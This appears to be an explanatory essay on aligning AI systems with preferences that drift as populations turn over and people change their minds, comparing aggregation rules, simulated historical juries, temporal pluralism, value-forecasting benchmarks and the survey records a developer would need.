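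*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes handling drifting preferences more simply, by giving older comparisons less weight in training. This method also does not distinguish between causes of drift, since a comparison loses weight with age whether the person who made it has died, changed their mind or still holds the same view.

### Juries from three centuries

Nobody has preference data from future populations, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. Each person gave weights to six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Three quarters of the 16th-century group were traditionalists, the 20th-century group was half traditionalist and half liberal, and 70% of the 21st-century group were progressives. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models put pairs of test answers in the right order 86% to 91% of the time.

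Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions under four voting rules. Plurality and instant runoff depend heavily on first choices, while Borda and Copeland use the whole ranking. The table shows which answers won most often across 200 random juries on the question of whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men.

| Jury | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
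|---|---|---|
| 16th century | No, God set man over woman | No, God set man over woman |
| 20th century | Votes for women, who earned them by their war work | Votes for women, who earned them by their war work |
| 21st century | Yes, without conditions | Yes, without conditions |
| Ten jurors from each century | No, God set man over woman | Votes for women, who earned them by their war work |

A mixed jury can therefore favor one population's answer instead of a compromise. Under plurality and instant runoff, the 16th-century answer usually won even though only a third of the jurors came from that century, probably because those jurors agreed with one another more and so split their first choices less. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings was 0.74 in the 16th-century jury, 0.50 in the 21st-century jury and 0.08 in the 20th-century jury. Across all three questions, juries from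 a single century chose the same winner under every voting rule in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three. A developer that keeps old jurors alongside new ones is running a mixed jury, so the voting rule it chooses can determine how much influence the earlier population retains.

The test illustrates the method but provides little evidence about history. Freedman set the moral profiles by hand and acknowledges that the winner within a uniform group "largely follows by construction". The simulated 20th-century jury voted under all four rules for the state to punish witches, which suggests that its profile poorly reflects what people of that century thought. The juries came from whole centuries, so the sliding window wasn't tested. No simulated person lived through a change of values, so the results can't show whether a developer should treat turnover and conversion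 differently.

### Four rules applied to the same change

A developer needs an explicit rule to treat turnover and changes of mind differently. In the version of the example where both happen, average support rises from 46% to 64.5%. The older group shrinks from 60% to 30% of the population, while support rises from 30% to 40% in that group and from 70% to 75% among the young. Suppose the developer's assistant advises against the practice, and the developer will reverse that advice only when support reaches 60%.

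| Rule | Calculation | Support | Reverse the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everything | 0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 75 | 64.5% | Yes |
| Hold the old composition fixed | 0.60 × 40 + 0.40 × 75 | 54% | No |
| Count turnover alone | 0.30 × 30 + 0.70 × 70 | 58% | No |
| Average the two dates | (46 + 64.5) / 2 | 55.25% | No |

Neither turnover nor conversion alone reaches 60%, so a developer that ignores either one keeps the old advice. With a simple majority as the threshold, all four rules would reverse it. At 55%, only the fixed-composition rule would prevent the reversal, and averaging would exceed the threshold by a quarter of a percentage point. A developer has to choose the rule and the threshold together, preferably before anyone has seen the figures.

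Averaging the two dates gives the same result as a sliding-window jury with a window of two periods, and it only delays the change. If the next survey also finds 64.5%, the average of the last two surveys becomes 64.5% and the assistant changes its advice. Under the fixed composition, the figure stays at 54% as long as the two groups keep their present views, even if the older group continues to shrink.

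Counting turnover alone is the strangest of the four, since it includes new people but ignores every change of mind. It might appeal to a developer who suspects that its assistant talked people into their new views. But it assigns the newcomers the 70% support that the younger group had before they joined, instead of using their actual opinions.

### When survivors speak for the dead

Holding the composition fixed requires the living to stand in for people who have died. The 300 older people still alive have to represent 600, so each counts twice. The 700 younger people represent 400, so each counts as four sevenths of a person. One older person's answer then carries three and a half times as much weight as one younger person's. If only 30 older people were left, each would count 20 times, and once they had all died, the developer would have nobody to represent the older group's 60% share.

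The rule may also give the dead opinions they never held. The 54% figure is based on the assumption that the 300 people who died would have moved to 40% support along with the survivors. If everyone who changed their mind did so after the deaths, only 30% of the dead were supporters. Using their last actual views gives 90 supporters among the dead, 120 among the older survivors and 300 among the 400 original younger members, or 51% overall.

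Statistical methods that treat death and dropout as the same kind of missing data estimate the average for what medical statisticians call an "immortal cohort", a hypothetical group in which nobody can die. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* warns that defining outcomes after death "may be philosophically problematic". *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* (Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman, 2017) discusses a study of lung function in Swedish twins aged 80 or older, in which 24% of the measurements were missing because the person had died and 27% because the person had dropped out. Wen and colleagues estimate the average among the people still alive at each visit, and correct only for dropout.

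The same distinction is useful for alignment. A developer can estimate former users' current opinions from those of similar people, but someone who has died has no current opinion to estimate. A developer could honour the last view that person expressed, but should then use that view, not the survivors' later views.

### Serving different people at different times

All four rules give everybody the same answer. Klassen and colleagues point out that a system making many decisions could instead satisfy different people at different times, which they call temporal pluralism. In the simplest version, each person gets their way a fair share of the time. Turnover would then change the shares gradually, and no threshold would be needed. Supporters of the practice would get their preferred answer 46% of the time at first and 64.5% later.

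Klassen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food since the start. It then multiplies together the counts from every check. Neglecting one friend lowers the product sharply, so the assistant can't get a high score by pleasing the other four. Developers can instead score a system only at the end, or after every decision, though Klassen and colleagues note that it may be impossible to do well after every decision.

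The scoring assumes a fixed list of people, so it would have to be adjusted for turnover. If a sixth friend joins after 20 dinners, their count at the first two checks is zero, which makes the whole product zero whatever the assistant does from then on. The developer would have to count each person only from the day they arrive, and decide how to treat those who leave. One reasonable answer is that they had their turns while they were there and have no claim on later dinners. That would also be a fairly natural way to treat the dead.

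Taking turns works less well for moral advice than for choosing dinner. An assistant that advised against a practice on Monday and for it on Tuesday would give each side its share, but few users would want its advice.

### Predicting where values are going

A more ambitious approach is to model the direction of moral change, so that an AI system doesn't have to wait for people's values to move. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a set of tests for this from historical texts dating from 1221 to 2022. They tuned language models on the texts of each century from the 13th to the 21st, and used these as stand-ins for the people of the time. There are three tests:

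- **PG-Follow** measures how well an AI system keeps up with each century's values as they change.
- **PG-Predict** measures how close the system comes to the values of later centuries.
- **PG-Coevolve** lets the system influence the simulated people as well, and measures how far their values advance.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems retrained on the current century's preferences with systems trained on a forecast. Straight-line forecasts never scored highest. More complex forecasts did better than plain retraining in some settings, including PG-Predict with standard RLHF. But plain retraining scored highest even on PG-Predict when the method trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

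Forecasters of values have a practical reason to separate turnover from conversion, because turnover stops having an effect once the older group has been replaced. In the example, a straight line through 46% and 64.5% gives 83% for the next period and an impossible 101.5% for the one after. Forecasting by group is more sensible. After another period of the same turnover, nobody is left in the older group, so overall support equals the younger group's. If that keeps rising by five points per period, it would be 80% then and 85% a period later.

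ProgressGym can't separate population turnover from change within individuals, because it has a single model of each size for each century and no individuals to follow. In PG-Coevolve, the researchers update the simulated human by training it on the next century's outputs. This treats eight centuries of births and deaths as if one person had kept learning throughout. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the sources also change over time. If one century's collection contained more legal documents than another's, its model might seem more respectful of authority even though ordinary people's values were the same.

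Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. But PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve reward closeness to the values of later centuries, whatever those values were. These tests would count a shift as progress even if it happened only because one side had larger families.

### The records a developer would need

Any rule that treats turnover and conversion differently requires a developer to know who answered and when. Survey researchers distinguish net change (change in the average) from gross change (change in individual people). Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023) explain that repeat interviews measure gross change and some surveys also recruit new people to measure net change. Freedman's sliding window recruits only new people, so it can measure only net change.

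Official surveys often track changes in people's answers and keep the sample representative by replacing only part of it each time. According to the encyclopedia entry *rotating sample design*, the US Current Population Survey keeps 75% of its sample from one month to the next and 50% from one year to the next. A developer could do the same with its raters, using the returning ones to measure how many people had changed their answers and the new ones to keep the pool representative.

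The developer would need at least the following records:

- an identifier that stays with each person, since Chen and colleagues could follow only a device or network on Chatbot Arena
- each person's year of birth and any other traits used to group people
- the dates on which each person joined and left the population and the rater pool, and whether they left by dying, moving away or losing interest
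- each group's share of the reference population at each date, from a source other than the rater pool
- a set of questions and answers that stays the same, so that a new average can't be due to new material

Some existing datasets have part of what a panel needs. In the dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes, the median rater completed 26 conversations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset would make a good first round for a panel if the developer could find the same people again.

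Even with a panel, some apparent conversion will be noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Few people revise their values in three days. If a developer found that 70% of strong preferences were unchanged after two years, it would therefore have little evidence of conversion, because nearly as many changed after three days in this study. Ten people are too few to set a general standard, but a developer could run the same short retest on its own raters.

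*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same rater may judge differently under different working conditions, so a developer should also record conditions such as session length and the instructions given. Random changes in judgment distort group averages less than individual histories, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. A developer that only needs the four figures in the table can therefore use noisier data than one that wants to identify which people changed their minds.

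### What each rule commits the developer to

Following every change in a population's values, including changes caused by turnover, requires the fewest records, because a good sample of the current population is enough. The developer must accept the views of whoever joins that population, so the rule for membership has to be sound. Averaging earlier and current views requires only two surveys with known dates, but the developer then acts on partly outdated views during every change, including changes that correct a mistake.

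To hold composition fixed, the developer must choose a starting date and a way of dividing people into groups. The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of rule. If the developer had grouped people by sex instead of year of birth, and men and women had died and joined in equal numbers, the groups' shares would not have changed. Holding them fixed would then have given 64.5%, the same as following everything, and the developer would have reversed the assistant's advice while believing it had excluded turnover. Counting turnover alone has the same weakness, since the developer would have found no turnover between groups defined by sex and left the figure at 46%.

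A developer that wants to track the original members has to keep asking those same people, rather than rely on groups, and decide in advance what to do as they die. Chen and colleagues recommend that evaluation platforms publish a measure against a fixed standard alongside a current one. A developer could similarly publish both the 54% and the 64.5%, and say which its assistant follows.
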